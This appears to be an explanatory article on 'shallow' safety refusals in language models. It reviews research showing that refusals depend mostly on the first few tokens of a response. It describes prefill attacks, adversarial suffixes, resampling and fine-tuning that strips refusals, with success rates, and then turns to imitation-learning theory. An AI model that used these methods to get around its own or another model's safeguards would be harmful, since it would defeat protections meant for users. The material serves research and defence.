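# Compounding error and the concentration of refusals in the first tokens of a response

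## What are teacher forcing, refusal training and prefilled starts?

Language models trained to turn down harmful requests usually refuse in the first few words of a response. If someone replaces those words with the start of a harmful answer, many models continue it. This weakness is called shallow refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named it "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and traced several known attacks to it.

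One possible explanation for shallow refusal comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. If the program has seen only situations the expert gets into, one mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, which can lead to more mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error. Whether it explains shallow refusal depends on how a model generates text and what examples it is trained on.

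### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it takes the user's request and the response so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, not always the most probable, and adds it to the end. The model then runs again on the longer text. Ordinary generation has no step for deleting earlier tokens.

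The part of the response already written is the prefix. Write x for the request and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is then a product of next-token probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A response is therefore a path that starts at the empty prefix, with each token leading to one of many possible longer prefixes. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treat the prefixes as states and the tokens as actions, which allows a theory built for robots and game players to apply to text.

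In the formula, the probabilities for the next word depend on the prefix but not on who wrote it. The fifth word of a response has the same probabilities whether the model wrote the first four words or someone else typed them in.

### Teacher forcing

Developers first make a base model by pretraining, which trains a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The standard procedure is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the tokens that precede it in the reference text. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) describes this as supplying the observed values of a sequence as inputs during training.

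The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with the French sentence "Ils regardent." The model receives a start marker and has to predict "Ils". It then receives "Ils" and has to predict "regardent", then the full stop, then the end of the text. If it gets the second word badly wrong, the loss at that position is large, but the model still receives the correct word before predicting the full stop, so the error doesn't affect later predictions in the sentence.

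The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, added up over positions:

Loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product above into a sum, so each position contributes its own term and its own adjustment to the model's weights. In use, the model has no reference text and has to continue from prefixes it wrote itself. This mismatch between the prefixes in training and those in use is called exposure bias.

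### How developers train a refusal

A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Further training turns it into an aligned model, which is helpful and declines harmful requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and, most recently, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Refusals come mainly from the first two. The methods train the model on prefixes from different sources.

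**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** is teacher forcing on example answers. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators write prompts that might provoke unsafe behavior, then write the safe response the model should give. The loss covered only the answer tokens. The annotators wrote the prefixes used in this stage, and an annotator writing a refusal starts refusing at the first word.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a language model on responses it writes itself, so the prefixes are its own. This is called on-policy training. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model's weights so that its responses score higher. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the reward model gives one score to a complete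 response.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced **direct preference optimization (DPO)** in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO skips the reward model and the sampling during training. It uses a fixed set of response pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The prefixes come from these responses, which an earlier version of the model usually wrote.

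DPO needs a closer look, because the rejected response may be a harmful one. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write its loss for a refusal r and a harmful answer h:

Loss = − log σ( β [ log P(r | x) / P₀(r | x) − log P(h | x) / P₀(h | x) ] )

Here P₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant that scales the comparison, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term log P(h | x) is a sum of the log probabilities of the tokens in h, each conditioned on x and the harmful tokens before it. So DPO does train the model on harmful prefixes, and it teaches the model to make the next harmful token less likely. But it doesn't teach the model to write a refusal after those prefixes, and it can lower the sum just as well by making only the first token less likely.

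Real pipelines also blur the categories. Meta gathered only a few thousand supervised safety examples before switching entirely to RLHF for safety. Much of that RLHF was rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the chosen answer is then used for ordinary fine-tuning. Meta sampled answers only from its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on them. In that stage, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Qi and colleagues use throughout their experiments, therefore learned from prefixes that a different model had written. Knowing that it was "trained with RLHF" is not enough to tell how much of its own text it trained on.

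The training process also included harmful text. In Meta's safety comparisons, 35 percent of the pairs contained two unsafe responses and another 18 percent contained one. But those comparisons trained the reward model to score complete responses, so nobody had to write text showing how a half-written harmful answer should turn into a refusal.

Qi and colleagues argue that refusals beginning with several words of compliance are scarce in training because human writers don't naturally produce them. They also argue that during RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would do after one.

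Ouyang and colleagues' models illustrate the general recipe better than they illustrate refusal training, because their labelers prioritized helpfulness during training even when a request was potentially harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer training target, used for OpenAI's GPT-5. The reward penalizes unsafe output according to its severity and gives credit for safe help, including a partial answer or a redirection, so a good response to a borderline request need no longer open with a stock apology. The training still consists of a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning, so the question of whose prefixes the model sees still applies.

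### Prefilled starts and how researchers measure their effect

Prefilling means writing the opening of the model's response and letting the model continue. It began as a convenience for programmers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of the company's older documentation, recommends it for skipping introductions and forcing a data format. A developer who supplies an opening brace, for example, gets a data object without preamble. In the page's example, a user asks Claude for its favorite color, and the prefilled answer ends at "it would be green because".

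A prefilled harmful start is the same operation with the opening of a harmful answer. A harmless stand-in shows what changes. Suppose a bakery has trained a chatbot never to give out the recipe for its lemon cake, and a customer asks for the recipe. If the refusal is shallow, the chatbot behaves like this:

| Response so far | Who wrote it | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | "I can't share that recipe, but …" |
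| "I can't" | The chatbot or anyone else | "share that recipe, but …" |
| "Cream the butter" | Someone else | "with the sugar, then add the eggs …" |

The request and weights are the same in every row, and only the prefix differs. With a deeper refusal, the last row would continue with something like "Actually, I can't share this one."

Whether an outsider can prefill depends on who runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) release notes state that Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, does not support prefilling. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from that generation on return an error if a request ends in a partial response, while earlier models still accept one. The same page lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among the former uses of prefilling. These restrictions don't affect models with published weights, because whoever runs such a model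 controls all of its input text. Blocking prefills in an interface also doesn't show how the underlying model would continue one. Research on shallow refusal uses prefilling mainly to measure how a model continues from a chosen prefix.

Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully under a given attack. Qi and colleagues use HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and have GPT-4 judge each output. When there is no attack, they call this share the harmfulness rate. An ASR depends on the requests, the judge and the attack, including the number of tokens prefilled, so figures from papers that differ on these points are not directly comparable.

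An ASR comes from finished responses, and it cannot locate the position at which two models part ways. For that, researchers compare next-token probabilities using KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q over the same tokens:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × log [ p(token) / q(token) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a harmful answer. If an aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and its base model gives 0.30 and 0.70, the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.30) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.70), or about 1.09 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives about 2.13, so the order matters.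 If both models give 0.90 and 0.10 at some later position, the divergence there is zero, and safety training has changed nothing at that prefix.

Qi and colleagues compute the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each position of a harmful answer and find that most of the difference lies in the first few tokens. RLHF also uses KL divergence, to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, so a change in the model's behavior improves the objective only if the added reward exceeds the added penalty.

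### The one-token extreme

Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case of a refusal that looks perfect but depends entirely on the first token. Suppose a model gives the first token of a 200-token harmful answer a probability of 0, and each later token a probability of 1 given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 0, so the model will never write it on its own. But if someone supplies the first token, the model will write the other 199 with certainty.

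Another model can reach nearly the same total by giving each of the 200 tokens a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, about 7 in 10 billion. Supplying the first token raises that only to about 8 in 10 billion, because the model still has 199 chances to depart from the answer. These figures cover one exact wording, and the model might still do harm in other words, so a low figure does not guarantee safety. A test that lets both models answer from an empty response would hardly distinguish them, and neither would a training objective that depended only on the total probability of the harmful answer.

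Real models lie somewhere between these cases, and Qi and colleagues' measurements put several of them close to the first. Compounding error could be the cause, if a harmful start puts the model among prefixes it never trained on and each bad token makes the next one more likely. The cause could also be missing data. If the training data had no refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer, the model may never have learned to write one, and errors need not build up at all. Lyu and colleagues instead propose that training concentrates its updates on the first tokens of a refusal, because a base model can already predict the rest from the opening words.

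## How do we know that refusals are concentrated in the first tokens?

Qi and colleagues produced the first systematic evidence by comparing base and aligned versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Later researchers have repeated parts of the work on newer models, and the results differ a good deal between models.

### A few words can make a base model refuse

On the 330 HEx-PHI requests, the aligned Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and the aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time. To test how much refusal depends on such openings, Qi and colleagues began each of the base models' responses with a refusal opening and let the models continue.

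| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

With no opening supplied, the aligned versions gave harmful answers 0 percent (Llama) and 2.1 percent (Gemma) of the time. Starting a base model's response with five words of refusal therefore brings its rate of harmful answers close to that of a safety-trained model. The base model has already learned in pretraining that text beginning "I cannot fulfill" seldom goes on to comply. A bare apology works less well, presumably because people often apologize and then help anyway.

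The experiment proves that training could make a base model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words and leaving everything after them unchanged. It doesn't establish whether Meta's and Google's training took this shortcut, because a model with much more thorough safety training might also open with "I cannot".

The 96 percent figures are also based only on counting phrases. A keyword count treats "I cannot recommend this, but the usual method is …" as a refusal, even if the rest of the answer would help someone do harm. It can also miss a refusal that is worded unusually. The harmfulness rates in the table avoid these problems because GPT-4 judged the content of the answers.

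### Where aligned and base models differ

To test whether training had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers, which aligned models rarely write. They collected answers to all 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo whose safety training earlier researchers had undone. They then computed the KL divergence of the aligned model's next-token distribution from the base model's at every position in each answer.

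For both Llama and Gemma, the aligned model's next-token predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model does. The aligned and base models receive identical prefixes, so the divergence can't come from differences in their input.

A low divergence can still matter, because a small difference can act again at every token. Suppose that at each position of a harmful answer the base model has a 0.01 percent chance of breaking off to refuse, and the aligned model has a 1 percent chance. If we lump all other tokens together, the divergence at each position is:

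0.01 × log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036

That is about a thirtieth of the 1.09 in the earlier two-token example, and it would look almost flat on a graph scaled to fit a peak at the first token. But over 200 tokens, the aligned model would break off with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, compared with 2 percent for the base model. The KL curve alone can't rule out a model like this, so researchers also have to let the model write and see what it does.

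The curve also does not show where the refusal is determined. A model processes the whole request before it produces its first token, so it may already have computed that the request is harmful. In that case, the first token is only the earliest place where the result can appear. At later tokens, where the two models' predictions agree, the aligned model may still represent the request as harmful but make little use of that information.

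KL divergence also measures every kind of difference between two models, including differences in format. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request before replying. The model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that commits the model to a decision, and then fades. But both the model and its counterpart diverge sharply from the base model at the first token, because they open with an assessment and the base model starts answering immediately. Someone who had only the comparison with the base model could easily mistake this change of format for a safety mechanism.

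The researchers therefore overwrote the model's decision directly and found that doing so could make the reply safer or less safe. This is better evidence of what the reply depends on than a divergence curve. The experiment also shows that safety training doesn't have to concentrate its effect in the first few tokens, at least when the model has been taught to do something else there first.

In an ordinary language model, the first token in the text is also the first one generated, so these experiments can't separate the effect of position from the effect of order. Diffusion language models make this possible because they fill in a response over several passes, called denoising steps, and may settle a later word before an earlier one. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that refusal tokens in these models tend to appear both in early steps and in leading positions. The researchers inserted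 refusing or compliant phrases at various positions and found that words fixed in the early steps affected safety even when they came later in the response. Both kinds of phrase had their largest effects at the start of the response, so order and position both seem to matter.

### Harmful starts of different lengths

The KL curve suggests that refusals are concentrated in the first tokens, and prefilling tests this directly. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave the first few tokens of each to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and let the model write the rest. Each rate is an average over three runs.

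| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The rate is close to zero when no tokens are supplied, so the first five tokens account for most of the rise. Supplying 40 tokens instead of 20 adds less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the variation between runs. Later experiments supply hundreds of tokens.

At 40 tokens, 43 percent of the responses were still not harmful, so Llama-2-7B-Chat is some way from the extreme case where refusal depends entirely on one token. But we can't tell from this rate whether the model refused after all in those cases or wrote something harmless or useless.

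Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the opening words of safety disclaimers often stay among the most probable next tokens under attack, even though the model goes on to comply. ASR counts these near-refusals the same as cases where the model gives refusal no chance at all. The distinction matters for repair because a refusal that already ranks second or third should need less training to bring out.

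Attackers can also get past the opening tokens without prefilling. They can append a string of characters to the request, usually optimized to make the response open with agreement. This worked on 36.5 percent of the HEx-PHI requests. They can also sample many responses under different settings until one opens without a refusal, which worked on 54.9 percent. Qi and colleagues attribute both results to shallow refusal, and the success rates of all three attacks fell after they trained the model on recovery examples. If they are right, a company that blocks prefilling prevents the easiest attack but doesn't fix the underlying weakness. In the published version of their paper, they note that shallow refusal doesn't account for every vulnerability.

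### Removing the refusal by fine-tuning

The remaining experiments changed the model's weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 pairs per gradient step (one adjustment of the weights). With no start supplied, the ASR rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

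During fine-tuning, the loss was highest at the first few token positions. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each adjustment to the model's weights, was also largest there. After a few steps, the fine-tuned model's predictions differed most from the original model's at those same positions.

Part of this result was inevitable, because an aligned model gives a harmful opening a very low probability and the rest of the harmful answer a much higher one, so the opening accounts for most of the loss. To that extent, the result repeats what the KL curve had already shown. It also shows that very little training was needed to undo the refusal, which suggests that little besides the opening was preventing a harmful answer. It can't show that only the opening changed, because the model uses the same weights at every position and each training step alters all of its predictions to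 some degree.

In a second, more direct test, Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that penalizes changes to the model's predictions, strongly over the first five tokens and only weakly after that. The model still refused, which should not have happened if refusal depended on the whole response.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, first five tokens protected |
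|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 harmful answers | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.4% | 3.2% |

The last row shows accidental damage rather than an attack. Training Llama on harmless summaries weakened its refusals, and protecting the first tokens prevented most of this. The protected models still learned their new tasks. Llama scored 98.5 on database queries with protection and 99.1 without it, although protection lowered its score on grade-school mathematics by about four points.

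This experiment is good evidence that the opening controls the rest of an answer when the model writes the answer itself. A protected model opens with a refusal and then continues it, as even a base model would. The experiment gives little evidence about what such a model would do if someone else wrote a harmful start, because the model would not have written the protected tokens.

### The weakness in 2025 and 2026

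Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models with published weights from six providers and got harmful answers from every one by prefilling.

Their scoring is stricter than a keyword count. One of their two judge models rates how much an answer would help someone do harm, on a scale from 0 to 5, so partial compliance gets a partial score. In the main results, an attack succeeds only if both judges find strong help. The judges receive the request and the model's continuation but not the supplied start, so the attacker's words do not count against the model. However, the researchers give an attack several tries at each request and count it as successful if any try works, so their rates are not comparable with those for a single start.

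A survey of released models also can't isolate the effect of refusal training, because companies rarely publish everything they did. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained base models themselves. Their standard fine-tuning set had 240 refusals of harmful requests, which made up about 9 percent of the tokens, and the rest was ordinary conversation. Their attack used one fixed sentence of agreement. The rates are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

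| Model | Training | ASR without a start | ASR with a start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Base | 74.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | Standard fine-tuning | 6.5% | 65.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Base | 68.0% | 70.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Standard fine-tuning | 3.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | As released | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The rows for the base models show how much protection fine-tuning still provides once the opening is gone, because a base model mostly complies with or without the sentence of agreement. Little protection remains in Gemma2-2B, which complies 65 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for its base model. Llama3.1-8B keeps considerably more, at 43 percent compared with 70 percent. The same recipe thus produced shallow refusals in both models, but shallower ones in Gemma2-2B.

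The ASR of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, hardly changes with a start. When Pang and colleagues added their standard refusal training to Alibaba's, the model's ASR without a start fell to zero, but its ASR with a start rose from 2.0 to 6.7 percent. Its robustness may also be narrow. Pang and colleagues used one sentence as the start, while Struppek and colleagues used 23 kinds of start, and the 50 models they broke include members of the Qwen3 family.

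The content of the training answers also affects how shallow refusals are. Pang and colleagues trained models mostly on answers that an imagined person of good character would give to questions about personality, values and everyday situations, and rewrote the refusals in that character's voice. When the start of the response was supplied, the ASR was 23.3 percent for Gemma2-2B and 16.5 percent for Llama3.1-8B, well below the rates after standard fine-tuning. This method still used teacher forcing on reference answers, so teacher forcing alone doesn't determine how shallow a refusal will be. However, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already aligned, did worse with this method (28.6 percent) than with standard fine-tuning (17.2 percent).

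Much less is public about models whose weights are not. The restriction on prefilling newer Claude models still applied on September 1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (Anthropic has since upgraded both models, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.)

The card does report a measure called "full-turn prefill susceptibility". An investigator model inserts complete harmful responses, written in Claude's voice, earlier in a conversation. A judge model then scores how concerning Claude's later behavior is. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In some of these tests the investigator also wrote part of Claude's reasoning, which commercial users can't do. Anthropic says in the Sonnet 5 system card that the model was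 slightly more susceptible to prefills than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores are severity ratings, so they can't be compared with an ASR. They also don't measure whether refusals are shallow. After a complete harmful turn, Claude starts its next response from an empty prefix and has a new chance to open with a refusal, so a model whose refusals depended entirely on their first few words could still score well.

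## What does compounding-error theory prove?

Prefilling experiments show that many refusals fail after a harmful start, but not why. The compounding-error explanation relies on theorems about imitation learning, which researchers first developed for tasks such as driving. Under the best-known theorem, a learner's total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Later work has narrowed the conditions under which this can happen, especially for learners trained the way language models are.

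### States, actions and an expert

An imitation-learning task has T steps, where T is the horizon. At each step the learner is in a state and picks an action, which leads to the next state. A policy, written π, is a rule for picking actions, and the expert's policy is π*. Every action has a cost between 0 and 1. The learner sees only what the expert did, never the costs, and tries to do nearly as well as the expert.

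For a driving program, the state might be a camera image and the action a steering angle, with a cost of 1 for each step off the road. For a language model, the states are again prefixes, the actions are tokens, and the expert is whoever wrote the reference answers.

The learner's own actions determine which states it meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π for the distribution of states that a policy π visits, averaged over the T steps. The total expected cost of the policy is then:

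J(π) = T × (average cost of π's actions in states drawn from d_π)

Behavior cloning trains the learner to predict the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. (Teacher forcing is behavior cloning applied to text.) The learner's error rate, ε, is the probability that its action differs from the expert's in those states, averaged over the T steps. But J(π) depends on the states the learner visits, and ε does not directly measure the learner's errors there.

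### Where T² comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the cost of cloning that grows with T². The reasoning is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state:

1. Let εₜ be the learner's error rate at step t in the expert's states. The average of these rates is ε, so they add up to Tε.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so it visits the same states and pays the same costs. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
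3. After that mistake, assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 at step t and at every later step. That makes T − t + 1 steps.
4. The expected extra cost is then at most Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + 1 × ε_T.
5. None of the multipliers is larger than T, so the sum is at most T × Tε.

This gives the bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step, and each error costs 1. If errors don't spread, the expected number is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake, the expected number is:

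100 × 0.001 + 99 × 0.001 × 0.999 + 98 × 0.001 × 0.999² + … ≈ 4.9

About 90 percent of runs contain no error at all, and the others contain 51 on average. The bound gives 10, roughly twice the true figure, because the last step of the derivation treats every mistake as if it came at the very beginning. Longer tasks widen the gap:

| Steps (T) | Expected errors if they don't spread | Expected errors if the learner never recovers | Bound T²ε |
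|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

The derivation assumes that errors spread and doesn't show that they do. However, nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because in some tasks the total error does grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. His formula holds, for example, when there are two possible symbols and each item should repeat the previous one. If the program copies wrongly once, every later symbol is also wrong until a second wrong copy flips them back. With the numbers above, a program that errs once in a thousand predictions when given the correct previous symbol makes about 4.7 errors on average when given its own previous prediction instead.

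Ross and colleagues also saw cloning fail in two video games. In a racing game, a person drove laps of a track floating in space, and a simple program learned from those laps to steer using the screen image. More laps of human driving did not reduce the number of times the program fell off, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert's examples didn't show what to do there.

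### DAgger and the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the expert label the states that the learner reaches:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. In each round, let the current policy act, optionally with the expert taking over at random steps.
3. Run this mixture through the task and record every state it visits.
4. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
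5. Add these states and actions to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train a new policy on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

In the simplest version, the expert chooses every action in the first round, so that round is plain behavior cloning. From the second round on, the learner chooses every action and the expert only supplies labels, which do not affect the learner's actions until it is retrained.

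In the racing game, this version stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., it traveled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a little over 4,200. Ross and colleagues also tried recognizing handwritten words, which is closer to generating text because each predicted letter helps predict the next. A program that read each letter separately got 82 percent right, cloning with the previous letter as an extra input got 83.6 percent, and DAgger got 85.5 percent. DAgger's gain here was modest, perhaps because the image of each letter already contains most of the information the program needs.

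The guarantee for DAgger uses a different ε, the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the states that the learner itself visits. Suppose the expert starts out performing all T steps and hands them over to the learner one at a time, from first to last. Each handover replaces one expert action with a learner action, after which the expert finishes the task. The cost doesn't change if the two actions agree, and it increases by at most some amount u if they differ. The handover at step t therefore adds at most u times the probability of disagreement at that step, and all T handovers add at most uTε.

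It remains to find a policy with a small ε in its own states. DAgger trains each policy on all the data so far, so the average error of its policies over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy for the whole collection. At least one of them must do as well as this average in its own states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger has produced a policy with:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1)

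Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a convex loss function, which neural networks generally do not have.

With T = 100, u = 1 and ε = 0.001, uTε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. The comparison is fair only if ε is the same in both terms. It may differ because the learner's states can be more varied than the expert's, which may make it harder for a single policy to match the expert in all of them.

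### Recoverability

The number u measures recoverability, or how much one wrong action adds to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can easily recover. If a car drifts toward the edge of the road, an expert can steer it back within a few steps, however long the journey is. If the car goes over a cliff, every remaining step is a failure. Then u is about T, the guarantee becomes T²ε, and DAgger's advantage disappears, because even the expert's actions can't undo the mistake.

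Because u depends on the expert's ability to recover, it can be small even when a cloned learner cannot recover at all. DAgger helps most in that case, because the expert can show the learner how to recover.

The value of u also depends on how we define cost. If the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, u is never more than 1, because an expert who has taken over can't disagree with itself. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) points out that a method that treats all disagreements as equal might learn to drive a car off a cliff, because the expert just keeps going straight once the car is in the air, which is very easy to imitate. The paper's alternative, AggreVaTe, trains on estimates of the total cost of the rest of the task after each action.

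*How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that recoverability requires every poor action to do little damage, which is often unrealistic when the stakes are high. In text, a writer can correct a wrong date in the next sentence, so u is small if readers judge the answer as a whole. If a single wrong token spoils the entire response, u equals the maximum total cost.

### What an expert's answers cannot fix

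In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked whether any algorithm could avoid the quadratic penalty. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the expert may follow a different rule at every step. A clone trained on n demonstrations can copy the expert in every state it has seen at a given step, so it errs only in states it hasn't seen at that step. This makes ε at most about |S|/n, and the bound T²ε becomes |S|T²/n.

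They then proved that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. This holds even for an algorithm that runs through the task n times and queries the expert in every state it reaches.

In the worst case, the expert's action leads to a new random state, and any other action leads to a dead end where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the task. Asking the expert questions in the dead end is useless, so the learner gets the most information by following the expert all the way, which gives it the same data as an ordinary demonstration. This is consistent with the guarantee for DAgger, because one wrong action loses the reward from all the remaining steps, so u is about T.

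Rajaraman and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier case against cloning. Ross and Bagnell had described a task in which a learner with error rate ε incurs a quadratic penalty, but cloning would copy the expert perfectly on that task after a single demonstration. The example shows how large the penalty can be at a given error rate, but not how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach a low error rate.

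Bounds that depend on the number of states are of little use for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prefixes, so |S|/n is enormous for any real dataset. A language model has to generalize from the prefixes it has seen, and a useful theory has to account for that generalization.

### Cloning without the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replaced the number of states with the size of the policy class, Π, which is the set of all policies that training could produce. For a neural network, these are the policies given by all possible settings of its weights. Their main theorem assumes that the class contains the expert's policy, that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that training minimizes the log loss, the same loss that developers use for language models. Leaving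 out constants, the extra cost of cloning is then at most:

R × log|Π| / n

R is the largest possible total cost of a run. If each of the T steps can cost up to 1, R equals T and the penalty is linear in T. If the finished response gets only one score, R is 1 and its length doesn't appear. An attack success rate uses such scores, because a judge rates each response once.

The proof is about whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. Their runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so p is the same whether we follow the learner or the expert. A bound on p measured in the expert's states therefore also holds in the learner's states, without an extra factor of T. A run with a disagreement costs at most R more, so the expected extra cost is at most Rp. The log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the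 whole response, so minimizing them fits whole responses. With n demonstrations, this reduces p to about log|Π|/n.

The bound T²ε is still correct. In the earlier example, a per-step error rate of 0.001 gives p = 0.095 over 100 steps, and Rp is 9.5, close to the 10 from T²ε. But the older analysis assumed that n demonstrations reduce the per-step error rate to about log|Π|/n, the best possible guarantee if training only counts mistakes. Foster and colleagues show that with log loss, the error rate for the *whole run* falls to that level. If this rate is 0.001, the bound Rp is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200.

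This works only if the policy class doesn't grow with T. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses the same weights at every position, so it meets this condition. If every step has its own separate policy, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the quadratic penalty returns. Rajaraman and colleagues allowed exactly such policies, which is why both results can be true. The table shows how the guarantees grow with T and n when each step can cost up to 1:

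| Policies | Cloning with log loss | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | T/n | uT/n |
| Separate parameters for each step | T²/n | uT/n |

DAgger clearly helps in the bottom row if u is small. In the top row, it has no advantage unless u is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also constructed a task with only two states and two candidate policies in which every algorithm falls short of the expert by at least a constant times T/n, even if it can query the expert and u is 1.

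Cloning was tested on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards adjusted so that longer runs could not earn more. The gap between learner and expert did not grow significantly with the horizon in either. The learner had the same network design as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy exactly.

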